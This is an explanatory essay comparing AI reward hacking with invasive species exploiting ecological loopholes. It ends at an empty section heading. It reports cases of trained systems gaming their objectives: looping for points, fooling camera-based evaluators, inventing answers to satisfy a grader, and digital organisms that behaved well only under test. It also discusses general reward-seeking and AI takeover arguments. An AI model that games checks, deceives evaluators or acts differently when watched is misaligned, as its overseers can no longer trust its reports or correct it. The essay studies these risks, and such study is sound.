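# Would AI systems exploit bugs in new environments the way organisms exploit ecological loopholes?

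## What counts as exploiting a bug, and the separate questions involved

Computer programs that learn by trial and error often earn high scores in ways their designers did not intend. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress around it. The program stayed in a lagoon, circling and knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and ramming other boats, but on average it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

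Organisms also profit from openings that nobody arranged for them. Soon after the Second World War, military cargo carried the brown treesnake, a climbing snake that hunts at night, to the Pacific island of Guam. The native animals there had evolved almost without predators and, as Fritts and Rodda (1998) explain in *The Role of Introduced Species in the Degradation of Island Ecosystems*, lacked the defences of mainland species. Three of Guam's twelve native forest bird species still survive in the wild, according to *NWRC Research Areas*, a page from APHIS, the US government's animal and plant health agency.

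The snake succeeded in a place that was new to it, while the boat program succeeded on the course where it had practised. People disagree about whether trained AI systems would, like the snake, exploit weaknesses in environments they have never met, partly because they use the same words for different things.

### Gaps, bugs and loopholes

Environmental bugs and ecological loopholes are both gaps, meaning features of an environment that give an advantage by a route that nobody intended or nothing guards. An environmental bug is a gap in a designed environment (such as a simulator, test, piece of software or rule book) that the designer did not foresee. An ecological loophole is a gap in a natural environment, such as an unused resource, or a host or prey without defences. An exploit is a behaviour that takes advantage of a gap.

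The boat race involved a "bug" only in a slightly loose sense, because the game did not malfunction. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, but the targets on this particular course happened to be placed where that assumption failed. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) think the program would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the course had lacked a lagoon.

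The loophole on Guam had two parts: in 1945 the island's forests had no nocturnal tree-climbing predator, and the native animals were easy to catch. When Fritts and Rodda wrote, only one test of those animals' defences existed. It found that a native gecko fled from a simulated predator 37 percent of the time, while a gecko that people had probably brought to the island in prehistoric times avoided the disturbance 76 percent of the time. Biologists call the missing defence prey naïveté. *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* distinguishes prey that fail to recognise a new predator, prey that recognise it but respond badly, prey that respond well but lose to better tactics, and prey that over-respond and go hungry while hiding. Naïveté can shrink as prey evolve over several generations or as individuals learn within one, so an ecological loophole may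 close even though it has no designer to patch it, as a bug in an AI system's environment does.

Two further terms apply only where somebody has set a goal. Specification gaming, in the definition that Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) made standard in *Specification gaming*, is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. Reward hacking is specification gaming aimed at the score used in training or testing, though usage varies. Dharna and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that some writers use "reward hacking"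 only for what happens during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation, including after training.

Dharna and colleagues also separate flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment. The reward was at fault when a team working on the strategy game StarCraft II rewarded its agents for damage, including damage to enemy shields. Some enemy shields grow back, so the agents let them recover and hit them again. The environment was at fault in a case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, where a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground because the simulator's physics allowed it. Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment together define the task. The boat race could be classified as either kind of flaw.

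All of this assumes a designer who intended something. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped Lego block with Move 37, the unexpected move that helped the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Both were novel ways of reaching the stated objective. They concede that no objective test separates welcome surprises from unwelcome ones; the difference depends on what the designers wanted.

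Nature has no designer, so the snake broke no rule on Guam. Natural selection favours leaving descendants, with no further intention behind that standard. Specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a standard while missing its spirit, therefore has no counterpart in the wild. Animals can do it when a person sets the standard. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from a policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a captive dolphin in Mississippi that gamed a rule rewarding it for bringing in trash. Nature and designed systems do share unguarded rewards and a process that tries many variants and keeps the ones that succeed. We can therefore ask of both how exploits arise and whether they appear in new places, but whether an exploit is a fault is a question only for designed systems.

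### Training and natural selection

The process that tries many candidates and keeps those that score best is an optimiser. Natural selection is one, and machine-learning training is another.

Reinforcement learning is the kind of training that matters most here. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it has done. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that gains reward as it moves a mug closer to the sink and loses reward if it breaks the mug. At first the agent acts more or less at random. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's internal settings, its parameters, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely and those that led to low reward become less likely. After enough rounds, the agent has a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation.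 The designer's purpose affects this process only through the reward. For example, the CoastRunners agent received the game's score but no information about what a race is.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, first learn from vast amounts of internet text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach them particular skills such as mathematics and programming. Unlike a snake, a language model can therefore have learned about an exploit from text without ever having tried it.

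The likeness between training and selection has a mathematical basis. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

$z$ is the trait, $w$ is fitness (the number of descendants), and a bar marks an average. The first term is the covariance between fitness and the trait, which raises the average when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second term covers differences between parents and their offspring. The covariance can be positive even if the trait did not cause the success but only occurred alongside something that did. For this reason, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to language models to track traits that training selects even though the reward does not target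 them.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, takes the link further and derives a single form for natural selection and for the standard methods of training neural networks:

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

The change in the parameters, $\Delta\theta$, depends on a force $f$ (the slope of performance as the parameters vary), a metric $M$ that rescales the step, a bias $b$ that includes momentum from earlier steps, and random noise $\xi$ that lets the process explore. This is a good reason to put selection and training in one category, but a weaker reason to expect them to find the same gaps. The equation describes how a system changes once some direction of change improves performance more than others. It doesn't cover which gaps an environment contains or how a finished system behaves after someone moves it to a new environment.

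For that, the comparison needs matching stages.

| In nature | In machine learning |
| --- | --- |
| Natural selection in the home range | Training |
| An organism that arrives somewhere new | A trained model on a new task, with its parameters fixed |
| A population that evolves there over generations | The same model after further training on the new task |

Evolution is a closer match for the whole of training than an animal's own learning is, because a neural network usually starts training from random settings, whereas a newborn animal already has a brain that generations of selection have shaped. The snakes that came off the ships belong in the middle row, because their abilities to climb, hunt at night and eat almost any small vertebrate evolved before they reached Guam. Any change that selection has made in their descendants since then belongs in the bottom row.

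In the middle row, "no further selection" still allows further adaptation. An animal in a strange place can learn, and a language model can work out a new approach during a single task without any change to its parameters.

### Three questions in one

Arguments over whether AI systems would behave like invading species tend to run together three questions that could have different answers:

- Does an optimiser find gaps in the environment where it does its optimising?
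- Does the trained system use gaps in an environment it has never met?
- Are there gaps that organisms and people have not already used?

The boat race bears directly only on what an optimiser finds during training. To test whether the behaviour transfers to other environments, OpenAI would have had to run the trained program on a held-out course, one not used in training, without changing its parameters. If that course had no lagoon, the program might circle anyway and score nothing, it might race, or it might find a new way of collecting points that the course happened to allow. Only the last outcome would resemble the case of the snake on Guam. If OpenAI then trained the program on the new course and a new exploit appeared, that would again show what an optimiser finds during training.

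Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues similarly distinguish reward hacking in training from what they call deployment-time specification gaming, where a model exploits flaws in its task after developers have put it to use. By then, developers may not be computing a reward or updating the model's parameters, so the exploit may gain the model nothing and the behaviour must result from its earlier training.

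A system could be very good at exploiting gaps and still find few, because the supply of unused gaps depends on the world it operates in. *It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects on these grounds to a short story in which an AI system takes over the world, partly by infecting large numbers of computers. The post argues that other people have already infected the computers that are easy to infect, and that if a general-purpose model could discover new ways in, thousands of specialised models would have discovered them earlier. Some commenters answered that companies build and sell undisclosed software flaws, so many flaws remain available to exploit. Others answered that general-purpose systems have sometimes outperformed specialised ones, and that a new system might search better than its rivals.

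Those last replies are about a different question. The number of openings that today's attackers have left unused is separate from what a better searcher could find, so the post could be right about the easy targets and its critics right about the hard ones. Whether an opening counts as unused depends on who has been looking. On Guam, no predator hunted in the trees at night until an animal arrived that could. Designers can also leave gaps outside any simulator, through what Krakovna and colleagues call a failure of abstraction, so the supply of openings in human systems need not resemble the supply in forests.

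### Being able to and being inclined to

Whether a system can find and carry out an exploit is a separate question from whether it will do so unasked. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model that finds a security flaw because a user asked for one has shown only capability. Similarly, an animal may be able to digest an unfamiliar food but never try it.

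A model's ability to notice a gap and its tendency to use it are easy to confuse because the observed rate of exploitation depends on both. If a model exploits a gap in 5 trials out of 100, it may have noticed the gap only 5 times and used it every time, or noticed it every time and used it in only 5. Slightly more skill at noticing gaps would lead to far more exploitation in the first case but might change nothing in the second.

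Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that many existing tests of AI tendencies have this problem, because the test situations vary in difficulty. They also argue that the two quantities call for different mathematics. In the standard model of ability, the chance of success on a task is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

where $\theta$ is the ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the sharpness of the change from failure to success, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A propensity can be too weak or too strong, so they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, to get a hill with an ideal band in the middle. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious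 system and a reckless one both choose badly, even if their arithmetic is equally good. A tendency to look for unusual routes plausibly has the same shape: with too little of it a system misses solutions that the designer would have welcomed, and with too much it games the task.

Good behaviour is ambiguous for the same reason. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tests language models on simple grid-world tasks, warns that a model can appear safe because it has misunderstood the task. Bad behaviour in a laboratory is ambiguous in a different way. For *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), the AI company Anthropic deliberately trained models in settings that rewarded dishonesty, to see whether a model could come to rewrite its own reward. The company declined to draw any conclusion about how likely the models in everyday use at the time were to do this.

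One remedy is to make the exploit so easy that ability hardly matters. In a test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model has to complete a set of written tasks, one of which is in an empty file. The model learns that the grader checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Inventing an answer and reporting that the file is empty both take almost no skill. Even so, some of the weaker models struggled to get far enough to have a chance to cheat. The test's designers also acknowledge that relying on easy exploits may miss more complex ones that only the strongest models could carry out.

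## The case that trained systems will find unintended shortcuts in new environments

A model that invents an answer for an empty file barely has to search for that exploit. Most bugs are harder to find, but the first reason to expect trained systems to find them anyway is that training tries many different behaviors.

Suppose that one candidate behaviour in 10,000 happens to use a bug, and that each trial draws a candidate at random. A single trial misses the bug with probability 0.9999. A whole run of $n$ trials misses it only if every one of them does, so the chance of at least one hit is

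$$1-(1-p)^n$$

where $p$ is the chance of a hit on one trial. With $p$ at 1 in 10,000, a hundred trials find the bug about 1 percent of the time, while 100,000 trials find it 99.995 percent of the time. This holds even if nobody has any idea that the bug exists.

One lucky hit would matter little if training did nothing with it. But reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a high reward more likely, so the next batch of attempts contains a few more hits, and the one after that more again. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to forecast this growth. It deals with a training method called GRPO, in which a language model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm pushes the model towards each attempt according to how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. Two measurements, both available before training starts, predict what happens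 to a behaviour: how common it already is, and how much better it scores than the alternatives. The report works with the behaviour's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between attempts that show it and attempts that do not. In the simplest equation of the kind it uses, the log-odds rise by a fixed amount $s$ with each update:

$$L(t) = L(0) + st$$

A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 attempts starts with log-odds of about −9.2. If $s$, the increase in log-odds per update, is 0.1, the behaviour appears in fewer than 2 percent of attempts after 50 updates, half of them after 92, and 99 percent after 138. An exploit can therefore be rare enough to miss for the first third of a training run and still appear in nearly every attempt by the end.

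The forecasts were fairly accurate. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains in reward correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, using a constant that the developers had fitted on only one run. The same method predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, but it needs the misbehaviour to have a starting frequency above zero. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses a small simulation to vary how common a trait is and how closely it correlates with reward. If no available action displays the trait, training cannot increase it, however strong the correlation.

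### What a deployed system has instead of trials

A deployed model gets far fewer than 100,000 attempts at an unfamiliar task, since a user who asks for code might tolerate only ten. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of 1 in 10,000 of finding the bug, ten attempts will find it in about one task in a thousand, so blind search is close to useless. The model can do much better only if it raises $p$ by working out where a bug is likely to be.

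| Chance of a hit per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 99.997% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A language model can look for a shortcut by reading the test file, interpreting an error message, or recalling a similar bug from its training text. If that raises its chance of finding one to 1 in 10 per attempt, it will succeed within ten attempts about two times in three. Natural selection has no equivalent, since it can only keep variants that have already occurred. This is one reason some people expect engineering to outdo evolution at finding loopholes.

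The table somewhat overstates a deployed system's chance of finding the bug, because the formula assumes independent attempts and a model's successive ideas resemble one another. If its first attempt misses the bug, the next nine may miss it for the same reason. But many copies of a model work at once. If ten thousand users allow ten attempts each, the copies make 100,000 attempts in total, and one of them will probably find the bug. With fixed parameters, though, the other copies learn nothing from it unless the model can leave itself notes or the developer trains it on the record of what happened.

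So the arithmetic supports a strong case about training but only a weak one about new environments. To extend the argument to new environments, one has to show that they will contain gaps and that training gives a system some general ability or habit that helps it find them.

### Why scores leave room for gaming

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical reason to expect gaps. They compare the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, the score that training uses in its place. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average totals that a policy $\pi$ earns on the two. The pair is hackable if there are two policies for which

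$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from one policy to the other raises one score and lowers the other.

Their example is a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, so the true reward is the number of clean rooms. If the proxy reward is 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 to 0), but lower on the true reward (1 to 2), which makes this pair of rewards hackable. If the proxy includes both the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no two choices of rooms conflict in this way, even though the proxy is still incomplete.

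This second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. If the robot cleans the attic on half of all days, chosen at random, and does nothing on the rest, it averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The theorem applies to systems that may follow any policy, including policies that choose between actions with any odds. For such a system, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The only exceptions are when the proxy ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, and when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total. This is because a policy's total is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. One can picture the policies as points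 in a space and each reward as a slope across it. Unless one slope is flat or both run in the same direction, some step goes up one and down the other, and a system that can adjust its odds by any amount can take that step.

This result proves that a harmful step exists, but not that training will take that step or that the harm will be large. It therefore doesn't prove that reward hacking is inevitable, although people sometimes cite it as proof. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path that training follows, and they call their definition conservative. They also prove that for any finite set of policies, at least one pair of rewards is safe in a non-trivial way.

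*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a milder definition, under which a policy is reward hacking only if training on the proxy leaves it with less true reward than some base policy had. For a self-driving car, the base policy might be typical human driving. By this standard, an imperfect proxy can still be safe to train on, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a reward can meet the standard. Whether gaming is nearly universal or only common therefore depends on the definition.

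Skalse and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues that gives some evidence of how common reward hacking is. Pan's team wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, trained systems on them, and found reward hacking in five. Because the proxies were hand-picked, that rate doesn't carry over to the rewards developers use in practice, but it is at least far from zero.

Skalse and colleagues also point out that gaming can start suddenly. In some experiments, the true reward and the proxy rose together for a while, and then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Better training methods can have the same effect, so a proxy that was harmless with a weak optimiser may not stay harmless as the optimiser improves. In Half-Cheetah, a widely used simulation of a running robot, an improved method produced a cartwheel that scored so far above earlier results that it broke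 the simulator.

### What earlier optimisers found

Researchers in digital evolution had been collecting stories like this for decades. They copy small programs with random changes, select some of the copies and repeat, either to study evolution or to solve engineering problems. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers in the field for results that had surprised them, and published 32 of the 90 submissions. Some of the programs had satisfied a badly chosen measure of success, and some had exploited bugs that the researchers did not know about. Others had found better solutions than anyone thought possible or had arrived at the same solutions as living things.

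The collection shows that such surprises occur across many kinds of software, but it can't show how often, because the organisers chose a "greatest hits" from what people sent in, and people don't tend to submit uneventful experiments. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treated these episodes as nuisances, fixing the bug, rerunning the experiment and leaving the story out of the paper. That habit would keep exploits out of the published record, so the true rate might be higher than the record suggests.

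The case closest to the question of new environments is an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, described in *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021). Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The rates stayed level for a while but then began to rise again.

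The test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test and multiplied quickly outside it. Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied in the same way as those in the main environment. This slowed the rise in copying rates but did not stop it, because the organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, and it could then benefit from the task in the main environment. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

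Muehlhauser likens this to the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI system that behaves well under test because it expects to gain its freedom that way. The outcome is similar, but the cause is much simpler and involves no expectations on the organisms' part. Ofria's filter deleted every fast copier it detected and left any it happened to miss. When the inputs changed, the old trick stopped working, and a new one appeared because selection continued under the new rules. The experiment is good evidence that patching a gap while the optimiser is still running tends to produce another exploit, but it doesn't show an exploit surviving a change of environment.

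OpenAI saw a similar back-and-forth in 2019, when it trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, walls and ramps. The reward depended only on whether the seekers could see the hiders. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could move. The designers had more or less hoped for these strategies. The seekers then found that they could climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let an agent holding a box push itself along even when it was off the ground, and nobody had considered what would happen if the agent stood on the box. Hiders also learned to force ramps through the walls and out of the playing area, and seekers learned to launch themselves into the air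 by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle.

No designer wrote a reward for riding boxes. Competition with the other team pushed the agents to find this trick, since each new defence removed the reward for the previous attack. But the agents also needed an enormous number of games, all in the same simulated physics. Hide-and-seek is therefore evidence of what an optimiser finds in the environment it trains in, rather than in a new one.

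### Gaps outside the simulator

All of these exploits depended on imperfectly written programs, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem was the designers' false assumptions. The designer of the sliding robot, for example, assumed that the simulated physics would make walking the best way to move, and training produced a behaviour that worked because this was false. Designers make assumptions about real environments too, so the same problem can arise there even though the real world has no simulator bugs.

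Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a system that manages road traffic. Its designers might assume that the software routing the traffic has no bugs or security holes, probably without writing that assumption down or even noticing it. If the assumption is false, a capable enough system could score well by manipulating the routing software, even though no simulator is involved. This is a failure of abstraction because the system acts on the world itself, including details missing from the designers' simplified description. Krakovna and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as tasks become too complicated for anyone to consider every detail.

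Trained systems can also exploit the limits of human evaluators. In one experiment, a simulated hand was learning to grasp a ball, and people judged its success from a camera view. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The physics worked correctly, but the evaluators could not see enough to tell the difference. Krakovna and colleagues add that any reward exists physically, as a number on a computer or preferences in someone's head, and a system acting in the real world could in principle alter either. A traffic system, for example, might influence drivers to want journeys that are easier to provide.

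The traffic system is hypothetical, but there is a demonstration in real hardware. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells an engineer can rewire by loading a string of bits. For each candidate string, his equipment configured the actual chip, played both tones and measured how clearly the output voltage differed between them. Thompson bred the next generation from the best candidates.

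Thompson allowed only 100 cells and no clock, the steady pulse that ordinary digital circuits use to keep time. The cells switch in billionths of a second, so a conventional engineer would have struggled to time a wave many thousands of times slower with so few of them. After several thousand generations, the evolved circuit timed the waves almost perfectly. Thompson then found cells with no wired connection through which they could affect the output. Under the usual description of a digital chip, these cells did nothing, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them at a fixed value. They were apparently influencing their neighbours through some physical side effect in the silicon.

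This is a failure of abstraction with no simulator involved. Engineers treat the cells as switches that are either on or off and that interact only through their wires. Evolution worked on the physical chip, where neither assumption is quite true. Another evolved circuit, described by Bird and Layzell in 2002, picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own oscillation, as Skalse and colleagues recount. Thompson's circuit used an unforeseen method to do what he had asked, so it is more like AlphaGo's Move 37 than the flipped Lego block.

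The circuit also failed on another chip of the same type, which matched the first in every respect the manufacturer cared about but lacked the physical quirks the circuit relied on. Even on an unused area of the original chip, it performed slightly worse until about a hundred further generations of evolution there restored it. The finished exploit did not transfer, but the process that produced it adapted quickly to the new location. Both results matter when using Thompson's circuit as evidence that AI will exploit the real world.

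Roboticists face the same problem, which they call the reality gap, when they train a controller in simulation and run it on a real machine. Simulators never model friction, motor delays or contact between surfaces exactly, and training tends to find behaviors that score well because of these errors. The errors are absent on the real robot, so it often stumbles or falls. The sliding robot relied on faulty physics and would probably not get far across a real floor.

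The usual remedy is to make training more varied. In the 1990s Nick Jakobi, also at Sussex, added noise to simulators so that evolved controllers could not rely on the simulators' inaccuracies. Engineers now often use a broader version called domain randomisation, which changes friction, weights and delays from one training episode to the next. A trick that needs one particular value of friction then fails in most episodes, and training discards it. The remaining behaviour works across the whole range, so it is more likely to work on the real machine too.

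Varying the simulator removes strategies that depend on the features that vary, but it can preserve an exploit that depends on a feature that stays the same. If every version has the same fault in its collision code, a strategy that exploits it will keep earning reward however much the friction varies.

### From varied training to a general habit

Language models now train on large collections of different tasks, all of which have some way of scoring the result. A system could therefore do well in all of them by working out how the scoring works and producing whatever scores well. This is the best argument that a tendency to exploit, rather than any one exploit, would carry over to new environments.

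The earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of why variety would help. Suppose training has 100,000 trials in total, and each environment has its own bug, which one candidate in 10,000 would hit. With 10 environments, each gets 10,000 trials, and training finds the local bug in about 63 percent of them. With 1,000 environments, each gets only 100 trials, and training finds the bug in about 1 percent. More variety therefore makes training less likely to find each local bug, but a habit that works everywhere, such as checking what the grader measures, still benefits from all 100,000 trials.

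In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) raise the possibility of a "general reward hacker", a model that regularly games its reward in many kinds of situations, including ones it never encountered in training. They argue that some kinds of reasoning help a model game its reward in almost any environment, especially reasoning about how someone will evaluate the answer. Training that rewards an exploit in one environment may also strengthen this reasoning, which can then produce different exploits elsewhere. Their examples include a medical assistant that recommends the most profitable treatments and an analyst that adjusts the figures to suit the boss.

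They list three ways a model might come to game a task. It may have imitated people who did so in its training text, stumbled on the exploit during reinforcement learning, or learned to game other tasks and carried the behaviour over. They think imitation and accident mostly account for minor exploits, because sophisticated ones rarely appear in human examples and are hard to hit by chance. In the formula, a sophisticated exploit has a $p$ so small that even training would not find it by chance. A model that already thinks about how to game its evaluation can raise $p$ enough for training to find the exploit and reinforce it. The hypothesis therefore applies to later training as well as to behaviour after release. Their own first test supported it, since training on some gameable tasks increased gaming on others, though the model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old.

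This hypothesis does not cover all reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn high reward and acts on the answer. The CoastRunners boat was reward hacking without reward-seeking, since the program had no concept of a reward to reason about. A coding model can also be reward-seeking without reward hacking if it notices that it could rig the tests but does the work properly because it concludes that a grader would probably catch it. Reward-seeking is the better candidate for transfer because a model can consider what the grader will check in any graded task, while circling three targets in a lagoon is specific to one game. But a reward-seeker will leave a loophole alone if it expects that using it won't increase its reward.

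*Physics of RL* turns the argument from variety into a toy mathematical model. It divides a system's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that work directly on the task. For each environment, the model tracks how often the system reasons about reward and how well it performs with and without that reasoning. Practice improves whichever approach the system uses, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. In a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant because it works better from the start, or because it starts out equally effective and improves faster. Adding environments increases the improvement that carries over, so a general approach can become dominant even if it is rare at first.

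In the simulations, reward-seeking needed more environments to dominate when it started out rarer. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplied the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor. If that held for real systems, making reward-seeking rare before reinforcement learning would delay the problem without removing it, because developers could undo the benefit by adding more tasks.

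The author of the model describes several of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic:

- Every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or does not, with nothing in between.
- A single number captures the tendency to seek reward.
- Getting better at the task directly does nothing to improve performance when the system reasons about reward.
- Gains that spill over from different environments simply add up.

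The result also holds only if reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skill does. Neither condition is guaranteed. A commenter on the post objected that the model ignores the effort that reward-seeking takes. A system that knows what the grader rewards still has to write the program, so if reward-seeking relies on ordinary skill in every environment, the system might do better to spend its effort on the skill. The same commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favour arithmetic, careful reading and debugging for the same reason that it might favour gaming.

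Apollo Research published a more developed theory in December 2026. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Earlier discussion had mostly relied on verbal argument. The researchers checked the framework against several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

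That prediction holds only if the amount of computing stays fixed and the strategy works across environments. If a developer adds computing along with environments, the system gets as much practice in each environment as before, and the local tricks may persist. If most graders are hard to fool, reasoning about how to fool them wastes effort, and variety will favour honest work. The prediction therefore depends on how many training environments contain similar gaps, which developers can measure and change.

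Reward-seeking is also not the only general strategy that training could favor. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motivations that would all do as well as possible in training, and treats reward-seeking as nothing special among them. The paper also calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. One reason is a technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that using it need not teach the model to disobey. A model with good motivations can then score nearly as well as one that cares only about its score, so there is little selection pressure to replace one with the other.

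The early measurements are mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning pushed a model towards pleasing its grader. vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect.

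## The case that living things already exploit the gaps

Some people grant that an AI system might search very well for gaps but doubt that it would find much, because living things have been exploiting the physical world for billions of years.

Two arguments start from that observation. The first, the already-searched argument, is that natural selection has acted for so long that few easy gaps remain for a newcomer. The second, the containment argument, is that exploiting gaps is ordinary in nature, and that rivals, defences and trade-offs usually limit the damage.

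The two arguments lead to different predictions. If selection has already left few openings unused, a capable AI system would search for them and mostly find none. If exploits are common but contained, it would find many and usually gain little from them. A newly discovered exploit is therefore evidence against the already-searched argument, but is expected under the containment argument. Guam doesn't fit either argument well, because an easy opening there stayed unused until the snake arrived, and nothing then contained the snake in time.

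### Whether selection has looked everywhere

Much of the argument that evolution has already searched for these gaps comes from online debates about "grey goo", a hypothetical swarm of microscopic machines that copy themselves until they have consumed the living world. One participant argued that natural selection already favours organisms that are good at reproducing, so a machine would lose the competition for resources unless it had some capacity that life lacks. On this view, anyone who expects the machines to win has to say what that capacity is.

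The chemistry blogger bhauth went through the usual candidates and rejected them. The blogger suggested that when someone thinks of a new thing cells could do, it is often reasonable to presume that it is impossible, useless or already in use by some organism, although improvements are sometimes possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had suggested that animals lack diamond bones because evolution never produced the several simultaneous mutations needed to make them. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, by bhauth, gives a chemical explanation instead. Adding carbon to diamond requires highly reactive intermediate molecules, and producing those takes extreme conditions that nothing as small as a cell can contain. The calcium phosphate in bone, by contrast, forms from ions that dissolve in water and can be carried by proteins. "When strength was important, strong materials have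 evolved," bhauth writes, giving the example of spider silk, which can have a higher tensile strength than the same volume of steel.

One commenter asked why enzymes could not build diamond, since they join carbon atoms all the time. bhauth answered that the hard part is attaching a fourth non-hydrogen atom to a carbon. Many of the usual reactions pass through a temporary double bond, which a carbon with three fixed bonds cannot form. The commenter had some possible routes in mind but conceded that all of them had problems.

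They also disagreed about wheels. Yudkowsky knew of only three freely rotating wheels that had evolved, all of them molecular. He thought they were rare because a wheel and its bearing are each useless without the other. bhauth replied that large and small wheels have different problems. An animal could not grow a large wheel out of living tissue because the blood vessels feeding it would twist, and rolling is no better than walking on rough ground. bhauth also listed several more rotating parts at the molecular scale, including enzymes that unwind DNA, and concluded that rotation appears where it is useful.

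When organisms lack a feature, evolution may have failed to find it, or it may not be worth having. Choosing between these explanations requires a separate reason from chemistry or mechanics. bhauth gave one for diamond and has the stronger argument there. The case of wheels is less clear, because the extra examples show that selection can produce rotating molecules, but not that it has produced them everywhere they would help.

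### Near the best possible trade-offs

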